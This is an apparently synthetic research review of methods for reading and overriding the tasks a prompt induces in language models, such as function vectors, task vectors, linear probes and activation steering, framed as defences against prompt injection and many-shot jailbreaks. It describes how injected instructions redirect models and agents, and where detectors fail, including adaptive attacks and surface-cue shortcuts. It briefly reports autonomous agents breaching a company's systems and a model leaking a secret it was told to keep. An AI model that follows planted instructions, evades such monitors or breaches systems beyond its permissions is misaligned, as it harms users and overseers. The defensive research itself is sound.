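# Reading and overriding the task a prompt has induced in a language model, as a safety tool

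## How a prompt sets a task, and what reading or overriding it would mean

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training fixes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Most users leave the weights unchanged and describe a task in the prompt or show a few examples of it. Researchers call the model's ability to do the task this way in-context learning. Because the same weights are used for translation, arithmetic and verse, the information about which task to do must be in the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each prompt. An internal state that carries this information is called a task encoding. An auditor, meaning anyone who checks a model's behaviour on behalf of others, might want to use these encodings to find out what task a prompt has induced,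 and might want to cancel a task that an attacker has inserted.

A very small prompt is enough to show the phenomenon:

hot → cold, big → small, fast →

The prompt contains two demonstrations (worked examples, also called shots) and a query, "fast". A capable model continues with "slow". The prompt never mentions opposites, so the model has to infer the task from the demonstrations.

### From text to a task

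Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running total at a token's position is the residual stream. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step at the last token as

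h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + Σⱼ a(ℓ, j)

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, a(ℓ, j) is the contribution of that layer's j-th attention head, and m(ℓ) is the contribution of its multilayer perceptron. Attention heads move information between positions: a head weights the current and earlier tokens, mixes their vectors accordingly and adds the result to the stream at its own position. The multilayer perceptron only transforms what has already arrived there. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters that researchers often use for such experiments, has 28 layers of 16 heads each. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and here "slow" should come out on top.

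Every component in this design works by addition, so an auditor can add or subtract a vector halfway up the stack and let the remaining layers run as usual. Each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this fact to decide where to look. In the example, the last position is the arrow after "fast", where heads can gather the relevant information from "cold" and "small".

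In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) proposed that earlier layers then compress the demonstrations S into a single vector θ, and later layers apply θ to the query x. They write this as T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S)), where T is the full model, A compresses the demonstrations into θ, and f applies θ to the query. For the small prompt, A would produce roughly "give the opposite" without regard to "fast", and f would turn "fast" into "slow" without going back to the examples. The model doesn't have to work this way, because in an ordinary run every layer can still attend to both the demonstrations and the query. The word-pair experiments that test the proposal yield task vectors, taken directly from the residual stream, and function vectors, assembled from the outputs of selected attention heads.

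Written instructions might work differently. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) examines whether a model processes an instruction before it reaches the query or only at that point, together with the query. Only early processing would leave a compact encoding in a predictable place. This matters for safety because attackers often write sentences rather than word pairs.

Most of this research is aimed at an attack called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the weakness to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then trust the response as if there were a firm boundary between the two. Current models don't enforce one. An injection is direct if the hostile instruction is in the user's prompt, and indirect if it is in an email, web page or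 other source that the system processes for the user.

A many-shot jailbreak is a prompt with many demonstrations of undesirable behaviour, after which a model may answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied prompts with hundreds of these demonstrations. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning, which would make it related to the "hot → cold" example.

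### Reading and overriding

Reading a task means inferring it from activations, usually with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels. A linear probe computes z = w·h + b from an activation vector h, with learned weights w and offset b, and classifies the case as positive when z passes a threshold. A probe can only distinguish the categories in its training labels. If the labels record whether a document contained an added instruction, the probe can flag a new document but cannot identify the instructed task. Identifying the task requires either a classifier over a list of candidate tasks or a method that turns activations into words, such as the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate state. Probing is also correlational, as the glossary of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses, so a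 probe may detect information that doesn't influence what the model does.

Overriding a task means changing its encoding while the model runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. Steering adds or subtracts a vector. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Ablation removes a component, a direction or a feature to see what depends on it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes several substitutes for the removed part: zeros, an average over many prompts, or the value from one other prompt. Zeros are risky because they can push the model into a state it never reaches in normal use, and the resulting damage is weak evidence of what the removed part does.

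A more careful edit acts along one direction only. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, use

h ← h − λ · max(0, ⟨h, d⟩ − μ) · d

The direction d is a unit vector. In the attack tests, it points from runs where the model resisted a planted command towards runs where it obeyed. The inner product ⟨h, d⟩ measures how far the current state h lies along d, μ is the average of ⟨h, d⟩ on harmless prompts, and λ sets the strength of the edit. The edit doesn't change states where ⟨h, d⟩ is below μ.

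One reason to read a model's activations as well as its prompt is that the text alone does not settle what counts as an instruction. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, give the example of an email asking when the next model will be released. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the email is data. If the user wants replies sent, the same email is a request to disclose the date, which the developer's rules may forbid. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, add that instructions have no fixed grammar and that their effect depends on the model. For example, a command in base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, matters only to a model that can decode it.

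The model's answer can conceal that it followed a planted instruction, and for an agent that sends emails or moves money, the answer may come too late. A probe can work before the model produces its first output token. Abdelnabi and colleagues also tried asking models which tasks they had received, but the replies were often generic promises to provide accurate information and sometimes listed instructions that nobody had given.

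Overriding a task would test causation, which inspecting text cannot do. If cancelling a supposed task encoding stops the task and changes nothing else, the auditor has good evidence of what the encoding does, and perhaps a defence as well. If cancelling it has no effect, the result is harder to interpret because, as Ferrando and colleagues note, other components sometimes compensate for the one removed.

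Reading or overriding a task requires access to the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box access (queries and outputs), grey-box access (some internal states) and white-box access (everything, including activations and gradients). Reading needs activations from a suitable layer, and stored copies are enough. Overriding needs permission to alter activations during a run. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently. Its grey-box investigator is typically a company that deploys someone else's model and has logs and prompts but no internals, which would rule out both reading and overriding. It places the model's owner in the white-box position and an external regulator in the black-box one, so the parties best placed to read the task independently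 usually lack the access to do so.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an investigation that followed a real incident, in which autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation, and they could not query the main model involved. The paper's experiments suggest that auditors can accomplish a lot with modest access. For detecting lies in four open models, the only crucial hidden layer was the first one the auditor gained access to, which was nearest the output. That may not hold for induced tasks. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the most informative layer when probing for injected text was layer 2 of 32 in one model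 and layer 38 of 78 in another.

### Present, represented, carried out

Suppose a user writes "Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76." The text contains a command to calculate, whatever the model does with it. If the model treats the command purely as content, it will reply that the note contains a request for a sum. If some internal state marks the calculation as a thing to do, the model represents it as a task, but it may still give the same harmless summary because it follows the user's request instead. If it replies "100", it has carried out the command. Someone who sees only the replies cannot distinguish a model that ignored the command from one that nearly obeyed it. With "hot → cold", the model represents a task and carries it out even though the text contains no instruction.

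A model can also fail at the last step when following legitimate instructions. In one of Kariyappa and Suh's examples, the developer's instructions contain a secret code and forbid the model to reveal it, and a user then asks for those instructions as pseudocode. The model writes in its reasoning that the code must not appear, but includes it in the answer anyway. Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that written reasoning is an imperfect record of internal computation, but here it at least contains the correct rule that the answer violates.

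The middle condition is the hardest to establish because researchers can't label it directly. They know whether an instruction is present, since they planted it, and they can check whether the model carried it out. Dong and colleagues label each decision point by whether the latest tool result contained an attack, regardless of what the model did next. These labels separate exposure to an attack from obedience to it, but a probe trained on them may detect little more than the attack's presence. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' tests, the signal was about equally strong whether or not the model executed the planted task. It faded under a firm prompt to ignore instructions in the text, so it may reflect more than the presence of an instruction.

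Yu and colleagues get closer by holding the command fixed and varying whether the user authorises it or gives it as data. Their probe distinguishes these two roles well, but the request around the command has to differ ("execute" or "summarize"), so the probe may partly pick up the user's wording. For editing, they used a separate role direction instead of the probe's weights. This direction is the difference between the average activation for authorised commands and the average for commands given as data. In the model Qwen-2.5-7B, they copied the component along this direction from a run that called for a weather tool into a run that called for a calculator. At layers 8 to 16, the swap never changed the model's choice of tool, even though the role was readable there. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82–98% of cases.

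### Yardsticks

Most detection results are reported as an AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC measures ranking without setting a threshold, but a working detector needs one. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that score above that threshold. If one document in a thousand contains an injection, a detector that catches 95% of injections with a 1% false-alarm rate will catch 95 attacks in 100,000 documents and flag 999 harmless ones. This imbalance tends to be hard to see in test sets because attacks are so common in them. In Dong and colleagues' data for the model GLM-5.2, attacks make up between 16% and 25% of the decision points.

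A probe can also reach a high AUROC by relying on the wrong cue. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that simple statistics of the conversation, mostly position, score 0.91–0.98 in the standard evaluation, about as well as the probes.

The basic measure of an intervention is the attack success rate, the share of attacks after which the model does what the attacker wanted. A model that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of ordinary performance, usually the share of ordinary tasks that the model still completes. Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning into a model's reasoning at every turn. On the small Qwen3.5-2B, this cut attack success from 7.7% to 2.3%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell from 50.7% to 29.2%.

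A reliable reading has to work on tasks and attacks absent from the probe's training, at a threshold fixed beforehand and with its false alarms reported. It also has to beat a classifier given only surface features. Yu and colleagues tested this by reversing the link between quotation marks and role after training. Their probe still had an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen, while a classifier using surface features such as length, position and punctuation had 0.508. If the method is supposed to name the task, it also has to pick the right one from plausible alternatives, including that the prompt has set no extra task.

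A reliable override has to have more effect than an equally large push in a random direction, without harming ordinary work too much. A good reading helps less with this than one might expect. On simulated Slack conversations from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks, editing along Yu and colleagues' role direction left attack success near its 34.6% baseline, no better than a random direction. A direction estimated from successful and failed attacks in the same setting reduced it to 21.2%.

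The effect also has to last over multiple steps. In another set of AgentDojo runs, with an edit at a single position in layer 24, attacks succeeded in 25% of one-step runs and 84.1% of runs with three or more steps, though editing the whole tool output brought the overall rate down again. The effect should also carry over to other sources of text, but it mostly did not. A direction learned from tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks there from 85.2% to 15.4% but barely affected attacks through Slack or stored memory. Finally, the effect should hold against an attacker who adapts to the defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time without the fixed edit and 27.4% with it.

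## Word-pair tasks: extracting a task from examples and injecting it elsewhere

In 2023, two groups, Todd et al. and Hendel et al., independently tried to extract a task from a prompt that demonstrates it with examples and inject it into a prompt that has none. Both worked mostly with tasks whose answer is a single word, such as antonyms, plurals, capital cities and translations, because correct answers are then easy to recognise.

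### Function vectors: finding the heads that carry the task

In a crude first test, Todd and colleagues ran GPT-J on many prompts with antonym examples, averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12, and added this average at the same layer while the model processed a new word without examples. The model then produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. Some part of the averaged state evidently carried the task, so they next looked for the components that put it there. They searched only attention heads, since only these can bring information about the task from the examples to the last token.

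To measure what each head contributes, the team used corrupted prompts. Shuffling the answers in "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" gives:

hot → small, big → cold, fast →

The words and the format are the same, but no rule connects the pairs any more, so "slow" becomes a less likely continuation. The researchers first recorded each head's average output ā over 100 intact prompts for the task, each with ten examples. They then ran the model on a corrupted prompt p̃ and replaced the output of one head, a, with that average. The resulting change in the probability of the correct answer y is the head's causal indirect effect:

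CIE(a | p̃) = P(y | p̃, with a := ā) − P(y | p̃)

Suppose "slow" has a probability of 5% after the corrupted prompt and 12% once a particular head outputs its antonym average. That head's effect is 0.07. The average indirect effect, or AIE, is the mean of these differences over the corrupted prompts P̃ₜ of each task t, and then over the set of tasks T:

AIE(a) = (1/|T|) Σₜ (1/|P̃ₜ|) Σ CIE(a | p̃)

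For GPT-J, the team ran the calculation on 18 tasks with 25 corrupted prompts each. Averaging over tasks favours heads that help with many tasks over heads that specialise in one, such as opposites. The strongest heads were mostly in the early-middle layers and attended mainly to the answers in the examples. The team kept the top 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads, and 100 heads in the much larger Llama 2 70B.

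The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of these heads on that task:

vₜ = Σ āₜ, summed over the chosen heads

The same ten heads serve every task in GPT-J, and only their average outputs differ from task to task. To inject the antonym vector, the researchers gave the model a word such as "fast" with no examples. They added vₜ to the residual stream at the last token after layer 9, about a third of the way through the model, and let the remaining layers run normally.

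With this vector, GPT-J gave the right antonym for 48.2% of words. Over six tasks, the vectors raised average accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. Adding the plain average state at layer 9 raised GPT-J's average only to 9.5%. Results varied widely by task, and GPT-J reached 83.2% on capital cities but 19.7% on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense. These tests included only words that the model already got right with ten examples, so the figures measure how much of the model's in-context ability the vector recovers. Accuracy on all words would be lower.

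The vector seems to trigger a computation in later layers rather than supply the answer. Injecting it in layers near the output had almost no effect, although a vector that only made certain output words more likely should work there too. Antonyms also rule out the simplest alternative, a fixed shift from one word's vector to another's. If adding v to "hot" gave "cold" and adding v to "cold" gave "hot", then 2v would be zero, and the two words would have the same vector.

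Because the encodings are vectors, they can also be added and subtracted to try to combine tasks. Todd and colleagues took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, added the one for copying the last item, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The resulting vector should make the model name the capital of the last country, and GPT-J did this correctly 60% of the time, compared with 32% when given ten ordinary examples. The same method produced the antonym of the last word 7% of the time. An auditor therefore could not rely on this arithmetic to remove one part of a compound task and leave the rest intact.

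### Task vectors: overwriting the state at the arrow

The state at the last arrow of "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" mixes information about the task with information about "fast". Hendel and colleagues separated the two with a dummy query. In their method, the model first processes the examples followed by an unrelated word:

hot → cold, big → small, plum →

The researchers save the state at the last arrow after some layer L. They then run the model on "fast →" alone and, after the same layer, overwrite the arrow's state with the saved one. The saved state can't contain anything about "fast", because that word wasn't in the first run, and the later layers have no access to the examples during the second run. So if the model answers "slow", it must have combined the saved task with the new word. The researchers chose L for each model by testing every layer on separate development data.

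The experiments covered 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. With patching, the models kept about 80–90% of their accuracy with examples in the prompt. Without examples or patching, accuracy was only 10–20%. On antonyms, LLaMA 13B scored 19% with neither, 74% with the patched state and 80% with examples. The smaller LLaMA 7B scored 33%, 74% and 70% in the same three conditions, so patching did at least as well as giving it examples. The gap was larger on some tasks, such as naming the previous letter of the alphabet, where LLaMA 13B scored 50% with examples and 34% with the patch.

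To test overriding directly, the researchers also left the examples of one task in the prompt and patched in the vector of a different task that takes the same kind of input. The patch overwrote a single position at a single layer, and later layers could still attend to the examples, but the model mostly performed the patched task. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense ("go → went") and the patched vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. It named the first item of a list 78% of the time when the examples showed the last, and capitalised a letter 77% of the time when the examples showed the next letter.

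That is encouraging for overriding tasks, but the test replaced one known task with another. To cancel an unknown task, an auditor would need a neutral state to replace it with, and it isn't obvious where to get one. The answers were also only one token long. In a longer answer, the model could draw on the examples again at every new token, and overwriting a single arrow might not keep it on the new task. Hendel and colleagues list single-token outputs and simple tasks as limitations.

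### How well the methods hold up elsewhere

The first systematic doubts were about the kind of task. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) tests function vectors against in-context vectors, mainly in Llama 2-Chat 7B. Researchers compute an in-context vector from differences in activations between contrasting examples of a behaviour, such as toxic and polite versions of a sentence. They don't single out individual heads, and they add the vector at every layer.

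Function vectors did better than in-context vectors on all four precise word tasks: antonyms, synonyms, capitalisation and capital cities. In-context vectors were better at changing behaviour, such as making toxic sentences polite or continuing a negative sentence in a positive tone. On the latter task, the function vector pushed the model away from a positive tone. However, the effect of in-context vectors depended heavily on which examples they were built from, and at high strength they made the text degenerate.

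Brumley and colleagues also found a likely reason for the difference. Function vectors worked well on tasks where the 20 strongest heads had a large total indirect effect, and badly where that total was small, as with detoxification. Adding the vector at two middle layers instead of one earlier layer improved the behavioural results by up to 21.36%, so the vector held some of the relevant information. But the same change hurt the word tasks, and with more than two layers the model's fluency began to collapse. A many-shot jailbreak is closer to a shift in behaviour than to a word-pair rule, so success with antonyms is weak evidence that a function vector would capture one well.

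A second doubt is about the choice of model. The two founding papers covered five and seven models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested the methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. They wrote both interventions as one formula:

h ← αh + λv

A function vector is added to the existing state h (α = 1), while a task vector replaces it (α = 0). The strength λ is normally 1. The team used 11 word-pair tasks. To find good settings, they tried every layer and, for function vectors, between 2 and 1,024 heads and strengths from 0.5 to 64.

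Results for both methods varied greatly between model families and sizes. The study also covered DoLa, a method for making answers more factual. Across the whole study, many models showed no improvement, some got worse, and tuning didn't help for several families. Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the methods rest on flawed assumptions about how far internal mechanisms generalise from one transformer to another. An auditor therefore has to validate the recipe again on every new model. A failed injection also doesn't show that a model lacks an encoding of the task, since the recipe may have missed it.

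Later work suggests that even a single model may have several good places to look for the task. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, choose heads without corrupted prompts. They estimate what a head would normally contribute at a given token, based on its average attention over a large body of ordinary text. They subtract this estimate from the head's average output on prompts for the task and keep the heads with the largest remainder, called the deviation. The deviation can also replace the average output when building the vector. Measuring it takes only one run of the model per prompt.

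In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, the old and new criteria agreed on only two or three of the ten heads, and the two sets were in different parts of the stack of layers. Neither criterion was better overall. The table gives Adler and colleagues' accuracy figures, in per cent, after injection into prompts without examples.

| Task | Heads by indirect effect, average outputs | Heads by indirect effect, deviations | Heads by deviation, average outputs | Heads by deviation, deviations |
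|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 57 | 82 | 79 | 76 |
| Country to capital | 91 | 91 | 1 | 1 |
| Past tense | 47 | 87 | 96 | 93 |
| Country to language | 27 | 40 | 40 | 37 |
| Country to currency | 7 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| English to French | 0 | 10 | 38 | 26 |

Two nearly separate groups of heads can both make the model produce antonyms, so the function vector for a task depends partly on the extraction method. This complicates overriding, because cancelling one group's contribution may leave the other active. In GPT-J, the two criteria agreed on four to seven of ten heads and performed equally well, which is another sign that findings from one model may not apply to others.

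The same paper also reports results for GPT-2 small, a much weaker model. With the capital-city vector built from deviations, it answered all 120 test queries with the name of a capital, but almost never the right one. The vector determined the kind of answer but did not enable the model to work out which capital was correct. An auditor could learn something about the task from such an encoding, but could not conclude from it that the model was able to carry out the task.

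### What a single vector can carry

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer a theory of why some tasks resist. They conjecture that an injected task vector acts like one demonstration, blended from all the demonstrations in the original prompt. Their mathematics concerns a simplified transformer with linear attention, which drops the step that normally turns attention scores into weights adding up to one. If a single blended example maps x₀ to y₀, the simplified model's prediction for a new input x is, up to a constant factor,

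ŷ = y₀ (x₀ · x)

The inner product x₀ · x is a number, so every prediction is a multiple of y₀. A map whose outputs all lie on one line has rank one.

Take the letters "a" and "A" and represent them by the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A rank-one map can turn "a" into "A" by setting x₀ = (1, 0) and y₀ = (0, 1), and another can turn "A" into "a". But consider a prompt that asks for the opposite case each time:

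a → A, B → b, c → C, D →

The map now has to send (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, 0). Those outputs point in different directions, so no line through the origin contains both.

There are two exceptions, since a single vector can carry a two-way rule if the rule is copying or if it reverses a sign. Suppose a rank-one map W swaps x and y. Both are outputs of W, so they lie on the same line, and y = cx for some number c. Applying W to x gives cx, and applying it again gives c²x. The second application has to return x, so c² = 1, and y is either x or −x.

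Dong and colleagues tested the prediction in Llama-7B. With ten examples in the prompt, the model swapped letter case perfectly, but with the task vector it scored 55%, close to chance. It usually produced the right letter but often in the wrong case. When the task went in only one direction, the model scored 91% with the vector for capitals and 99% for lower case. Antonyms also work in both directions, yet the model scored 73% on them with the vector, compared with 83% with examples. This fits the theory if the model represents opposites as roughly each other's negatives. It is also consistent with the argument by Todd and colleagues that no fixed shift can produce antonyms, because multiplying by −1 twice returns the original word, while adding the same non-zero vector twice does not.

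The evidence from other swap tasks is less clear. When translating in both directions between English and French, the model reached only 54% with examples and 35% with the vector, so part of the failure comes from the difficulty of the task itself. Real transformers also have nonlinear steps that the theory leaves out. Still, the letter-case result is hard to explain in these ways, since the model clearly follows the rule when given examples. If the limit also applies to written instructions, one vector might not capture a rule whose operation depends on the input, such as "translate the text unless it is already in English".

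One remedy is to inject several vectors. In Llama-13B, with four examples in the prompt, accuracy on swap tasks averaged 67.16% without injection, 70.44% with a vector at the last arrow and 72.53% with a separate vector at each arrow. The gain is small, and the examples must stay in the prompt, which removes much of the reason for extracting the task.

Another approach is to compute a new vector for each query. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, assume that a good task vector should reproduce all the probabilities the model assigns when given the examples, including those of wrong answers. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In most of their tests, a smaller mismatch went with higher accuracy. Computing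 the mismatch doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an auditor could use it to check a vector on unlabelled text.

Their method, Linear Task Vector, runs the model on 256 unlabelled queries, with and without the examples. It then fits a matrix W that takes the final-layer state without examples and predicts the difference between the two states. For a new query with state h, the injected vector is Wh. A full matrix can send different inputs in different directions, so the rank-one argument doesn't apply to it.

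The tests used eight text-classification datasets, with tasks such as sorting news by topic or judging whether a film review is positive. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 63.48% without examples, 66.75% with function vectors, 70.75% with task vectors and 75.46% with the new method. With the examples in the prompt it reached 82.66%. The older function vectors barely improved on the score without examples, though they had worked much better on capital cities. Kwon and colleagues fit W at the last layer to imitate the effect of the examples on the output, so the new method's success doesn't show an auditor where or how the model itself stores the task.

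### Removing heads instead of adding vectors

Injection shows that a vector is enough to trigger a task, but testing whether the model depends on the heads that produce the vector requires removing them. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, cites *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025), which compared function-vector heads with induction heads in twelve models. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Function-vector heads had the greater effect on performance with a few examples, especially in larger models. This supports the idea that they matter to ordinary in-context learning as well as to injection.

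Wang then asked whether all such heads work in the same direction. The experiments used three small Pythia models, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and prompts like this one:

3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,

The label is A if the two numbers add up to more than 7 and B otherwise, so the right continuation is A. One family of tasks used rules like this one, about sizes and equality, and the other used rules about whether the sum was divisible by a certain number.

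Wang first screened for heads whose contribution depended on the labels in the examples, then compared pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules. Changing the rule shifts the model's preference between A and B, and Wang measured how much of that shift each head caused through its direct effect on the output. A head counts as a writer if it moved the model towards the right answer by at least 5% of the full shift, and as a canceller if it moved the model away by at least that much. Across the six combinations of model and task family, there were 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting heads that appeared in both families twice.

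Removing the cancellers, by setting their outputs to zero, raised accuracy on 500 new prompts in all six combinations, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Removing the writers lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points. In the smallest model on the size rules, removing the writers reduced the log-probability margin in favour of the right answer by 0.25, removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. A test that only removed both groups together and measured that margin would therefore have missed their effects.

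These results need some caution. Before any heads were removed, the models scored only 54.6% to 60.8% on the tasks, where guessing gives about 50%. Wang also chose the heads by a criterion other than average indirect effect, so they may not be the ones that make up a standard function vector. The results also depend on the method of removal. When the heads' outputs were set to their averages instead of zero, removing cancellers changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +7.4 points, and removing writers raised it on the divisibility task in all three models.

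The heads' roles also change with the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the heads that acted as cancellers on the size rules supported correct antonyms, and removing them sharply lowered the right word's score. The cancellers from the divisibility rules had almost no effect on antonyms, though both groups still worked against the right answer when the model had to name capital cities. A defence that permanently switched off a fixed list of heads could therefore improve one task while damaging another.

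## Where in a prompt the task can be read

The word-pair experiments mostly took the task encoding from the last token before the answer. An auditor inspecting an unfamiliar prompt also needs to know whether the task can be read earlier, and whether the same method works when the prompt sets the task with a sentence rather than examples.

### Readable in many places, usable in few

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, looked for representations of the task at several positions in each prompt. They used three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and repeated the main tests on three Qwen3 models. Their prompts put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer. These labels and the line breaks are the same for every task, so the tokens themselves carry no information about the task.

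The 14 simple tasks included antonyms, capital cities, picking the last of five words and counting the colours in a list of three. The team ran two tests at each position. In the first, they used a linear classifier to predict the task from the activation. In the second, they copied the activation onto the same token in a prompt without examples, as Hendel and colleagues had done at the last arrow. They searched for the best layer separately for each position.

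Copying worked at the colon just before the answer, but at the other positions accuracy stayed near zero on most tasks. The few exceptions, such as picking the first of five words, probably arose because the answer sometimes began with the same token as the input. But the classifiers identified the task almost perfectly at all of these positions once the prompt contained one full example. Vocabulary may explain part of this, since a list of countries can reveal the capital-city task, but the classifiers' accuracy also stayed high on nine list tasks that share their vocabulary.

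Li and colleagues describe the transferable encoding as "just-in-time" because it appears when the model is about to answer, fades during the next question and then reappears. They suggest that this timing avoids wasting capacity on a task before it is needed, but they didn't test this explanation.

The encoding before the answer draws on the whole prompt. With more examples, up to 32, the copied state restored more accuracy on 12 of the 14 tasks, all except the two counting tasks in Gemma. The models counted better with more examples, but even with 32 the copied state restored less than half of that accuracy. Counting may need intermediate results that no single state contains.

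The information in the two tests overlaps only partly. In the largest Gemma model, the team trained classifiers on the other positions and tested them on the colon before the answer. The classifiers identified every single-answer task perfectly, but scored only about 75% on list operations such as reversing three words. An auditor could therefore recognise a known task at many points in a prompt, but editing the activation at most of them might not change what the model does. The tests also changed only one token at one layer at a time, so they would have missed an encoding that works only when several positions or layers act together.

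### Examples and instructions

An instruction such as "Map country names to their capitals" can induce the same task as a set of examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares function vectors extracted from the two kinds of prompt. A large Llama model wrote candidate instructions for about 50 tasks, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each task.

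Instructions have no answers to shuffle, so the researchers corrupted prompts by replacing the instructions with token sequences sampled from the model, passages from Wikipedia or instructions for other tasks, matched roughly for length or probability. They used these corrupted prompts to find the relevant heads and kept the top 20 for each kind of prompt.

Injecting the instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, so written instructions also leave an encoding that a few heads can carry. But the top heads mostly differed between the two kinds of prompt, which shared 7 of their top 20 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The instruction heads also had smaller individual effects, which suggests that the model spreads this information more widely.

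Injecting both vectors together gave higher accuracy than injecting either alone in all the main models except the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. This could mean the vectors carry complementary information. However, adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention.

The team also built hybrid vectors by combining the heads found with one kind of prompt with those heads' average outputs on the other kind. Heads found with instructions, using outputs recorded on examples, generally worked better than the reverse. The heads that matter for instructions apparently also help somewhat with examples, while the heads that matter most for examples are less useful for instructions.

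A detector trained on the outputs of the 20 example heads in Llama-3.1-8B would not read 16 of the 20 heads that matter most for written instructions. It might still pick up an instructed task from the four shared heads. A probe on the residual stream in a later layer might do better, because the shared heads tended to be in later layers, where their outputs for the two kinds of prompt were more alike. Davidson and colleagues didn't train such detectors, so they report no error rates, but they warn that monitoring will be difficult when prompts mix forms or disguise the task. A detector validated on many-shot jailbreaks would need a separate test on written injections. Until then, its failure to flag an instruction would be weak evidence that none was present. Their results also don't rule out a common encoding that function vectors fail to capture.

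The best position to read may also differ. *Patches of Nonlinearity* finds that an instruction leaves a usable encoding at its last token, usually a full stop, before the model reaches the query. The researchers copied the state at that token onto a filler token in front of a bare query, using OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters. Copying two layers together often helped more than the sum of their separate effects. In the smaller model, for example, copying layers 3 and 7 together worked well on the question of whether an animal can fly, but copying either one alone did much less. An auditor who tests one layer at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that neither matters.

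A linear probe on these states distinguished eight instructions with more than 98% accuracy, even across many paraphrases. It worked on base models as well as on models trained to follow instructions. According to the paper, instruction training enables the encoding to select the right computation in later layers. A probe can therefore identify an instruction even when the model is poorly equipped to carry it out.

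In these experiments, the instruction always came first and ended before the query began. A sentence planted in a long email has no such marked boundary. One test instruction had two sentences, and its first full stop had more strong paths to the answer than its second. An auditor would probably have to take readings throughout the email, and each extra reading adds a chance of a false alarm.

### What each example contributes

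A prompt with many examples raises the further question of which ones produced the encoding. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, computed a function vector for each prompt, then restricted the last token's attention to one example at a time, plus the query. This gave a separate vector vᵢ for each example. They fitted the full vector v as a weighted sum:

v ≈ Σ wᵢ vᵢ

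The weight wᵢ depends on the example's position and is the same across a batch of prompts. On average, the sum had a cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector (1 means the same direction), and the fit explained at least 87.5% of the variation. Injecting the sum also recovered most of the real vector's effect on accuracy.

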